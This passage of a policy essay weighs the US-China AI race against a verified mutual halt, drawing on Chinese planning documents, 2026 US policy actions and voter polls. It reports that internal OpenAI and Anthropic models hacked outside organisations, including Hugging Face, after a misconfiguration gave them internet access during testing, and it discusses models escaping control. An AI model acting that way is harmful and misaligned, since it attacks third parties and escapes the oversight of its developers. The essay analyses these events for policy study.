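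Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and people outside the West rarely describe AI as a race. He and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

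Their evidence about China adds to the doubts that Stokes and others have raised. China's "AI Plus" plan does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, contains only a pledge to "explore development paths" towards it. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

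This is good evidence against a Chinese crash programme, but weaker evidence against a race of any kind, since Chinese companies are close behind the American leaders. The profit that people make from promoting the race is only a limited reason to doubt them, since a company can make money from a true warning. Some promoters also had motives other than profit. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded research groups that helped to shape Biden's chip controls. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder.

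Race framing can also be self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A mutual halt would need those people on the Chinese side.

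### From an accident to an agreement

Fear of uncontrolled AI could also lead towards a halt. People would first have to see the danger as real and close. Leaders would then have to recognise that an accident in the rival's laboratory could hurt their own country. Finally, they would need to present an agreement at home as protection from the rival, because one that looked like a favour to China would be easy to attack.

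The events of 2026 made the danger more vivid. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. In a later assessment, Anthropic said testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like.

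By September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter warning that AI could soon improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the American government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, without saying how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, though neither adopted a formal pause. The endorsement was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had filled its comments on the Action Plan with warnings about China only the year before.

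The administration's actions also changed more than its speeches did. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, officially voluntary licensing system for frontier models that the White House built up over a few months. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt, so an administration that said it could not slow down because of China was restricting American models more than Chinese ones. This is the best evidence from 2026 that alarm can override race framing, but the restrictions covered the release of finished models and left companies free to train better ones.

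In public, Trump kept describing AI as a race, saying in September that "We are leading China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. Some of the pressure in the other direction came from members of Congress, who demanded hearings on the July incidents, and from state attorneys general, who opened investigations into OpenAI. That September, other members of Congress proposed the ban on superintelligence that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation criticised. A domestic ban would not bind China, so it is open to Bessent's reply unless its supporters can also offer an international agreement.

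Calling for cooperation with China on AI can draw political attacks. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, called for more international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

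There is less evidence that leaders fear an accident in the other country. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party should fear one, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. It thinks the party probably trusts its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is an inference, but a post by the state broadcaster CCTV shortly before the September talks gives it some support. CCTV asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and to show that any rules would bind American companies too. A government that feared an American accident might ask for this, but so might one that suspected safety rules were a way to hold China back.

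On the American side, Bessent has spoken about dangerous Chinese models in connection with cyberattacks, so his fear seems to be mainly about what people might do with them. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to brief China on the Hugging Face attack and answer questions. Such a briefing would show Beijing that American companies can lose control of their models, and Chinese officials might then describe failures of their own.

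No American or Chinese leader has yet presented a halt as protection from the other country. Bessent called a pause impossible because China won't pause, so one might become possible if China would. The Center for American Progress acknowledges, however, that Chinese cooperation might not change his mind. Kennedy faced a similar problem with the 1963 test ban and had to make concessions to win over the military. A president seeking support for an AI agreement could emphasise that inspectors would enter Chinese data centres, although Chinese inspectors would have to enter American ones.

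### What American voters want

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but the policy they prefer depends heavily on the options pollsters offer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

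Support for a ban is much less stable. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested likely voters' support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved it safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban, also by a wide margin. This suggests that many voters who choose a ban mainly object to having no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe.

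Several pollsters have asked about China directly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes surveys by Swartz's polling company, Change Research. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Fox News asked registered voters about the speed of AI development in December 2025 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and about working with other countries in May 2026 (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

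| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% to 17% |
| Same poll | Same | Temporary ban, or mandatory standards? | 21% to 66% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% to 20% |
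| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Majority in favour |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk? | Split |
| Fox News, 15–18 May 2026 | Registered voters | Coordinate AI regulation with other countries, or act alone? | 51% to 49% |

People seem more troubled by falling behind than by losing a chance to stay ahead. Voters in one poll chose caution over racing to stay ahead by four to one, while voters in another split when caution might mean falling behind. But the two polls had different samples and dates, and Change Research still found a majority for stricter rules when it mentioned losing the lead in its question.

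The polls in the table compare different questions, so a survey experiment would be better evidence. Researchers would ask everyone the same question about a pause, but first show an argument about China to a randomly chosen half. Any difference between the halves would measure the effect of race framing. A partisan 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project is suggestive. More respondents agreed than disagreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. The pollsters concluded that the Chinese threat could soften support for restrictions, although only a minority wanted rapid development.

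Many Americans also misjudge which country leads in AI. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from 22 to 28 June, 36% of adults thought China had the more advanced AI, 12% thought the United States did, 18% called them equal, and a third were unsure. A voter who believes China is ahead may think a halt would make China's lead permanent, although a halt now would preserve an American lead.

Most of these questions are about what the United States should do by itself, so they are a poor guide to support for a mutual halt. A mutual halt would remove the fear of falling behind, which might make it more popular than a unilateral pause. But voters might expect China to cheat, or object to Chinese inspectors. The Fox News question about coordination is the closest to measuring support for a mutual halt. About six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, while about six in ten Republicans preferred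 to act alone. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of international coordination and 26% against, but its question was about sharing standards with allies.

A verified mutual halt may still appeal to both parties. In March 2025 Change Research found majority support for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's AI. A mutual halt would do both, whereas a unilateral pause would only tighten rules at home and chip controls would only slow China.

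Worry about AI has had little effect on elections. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not put AI in their top two, so a politician who ignores their fear risks few votes.

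That may explain why Trump has been able to keep a position that most voters dislike. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI, tariffs and the Iran war among the issues on which Trump is at odds with the public. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 19% approved of his AI policy and 52% disapproved. Even among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation and 18% did the reverse. Yet 40% of them approved of his policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure, so many of his supporters could probably accept a change of course if he led it.

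### Trusting only oneself

Fear of uncontrolled AI might convince each government that it alone should build the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. In May, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. According to a New York Times headline in September, Trump said that reining in AI would take only "a smart president." If the Chinese Communist Party trusts its own laboratories most, it could reason the same way, and every new accident would give both governments another reason to finish first.

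Distrust of the rival's engineers can make racing look like a safety measure. Suppose American officials think there is a 5% chance of losing control if an American company builds superintelligence first and a 30% chance if a Chinese company does. If the United States stops alone and China succeeds, the risk of losing control is 30%. If both race and the United States has a 90% chance of winning, the risk falls to 7.5%.

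But a mutual halt could reduce the danger further, because it would also stop the laboratory that American officials trust least. Using the same numbers, and considering only loss of control, a halt would be safer than the race if China had less than a 25% chance of secretly building superintelligence during the halt. If the two countries were equally likely to win the race, that threshold would rise to 58%. Officials who consider Chinese developers reckless therefore have a strong reason to want an agreement that binds those developers, provided inspectors can enforce it.

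This reply is weaker if officials trust their own country's laboratories. If American officials put the risk from their own laboratories at 1% and their chance of winning at 95%, the danger from racing is only about 2.5%. A halt would be safer only if China's chance of a successful breakout were below about 8%, a standard that inspectors might never meet. If an accident persuaded the officials that the risk from their own laboratories was 15%, that threshold would rise to just over 50%.

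A government should therefore be more likely to want a halt after an accident at home than after one abroad. The July incidents happened at American companies, so they gave Washington a reason to doubt its own developers. In Beijing, they may have confirmed the belief that Americans are more careless. A Chinese model breaking out of a test could change that belief, but the company responsible would have little reason to report the incident publicly.
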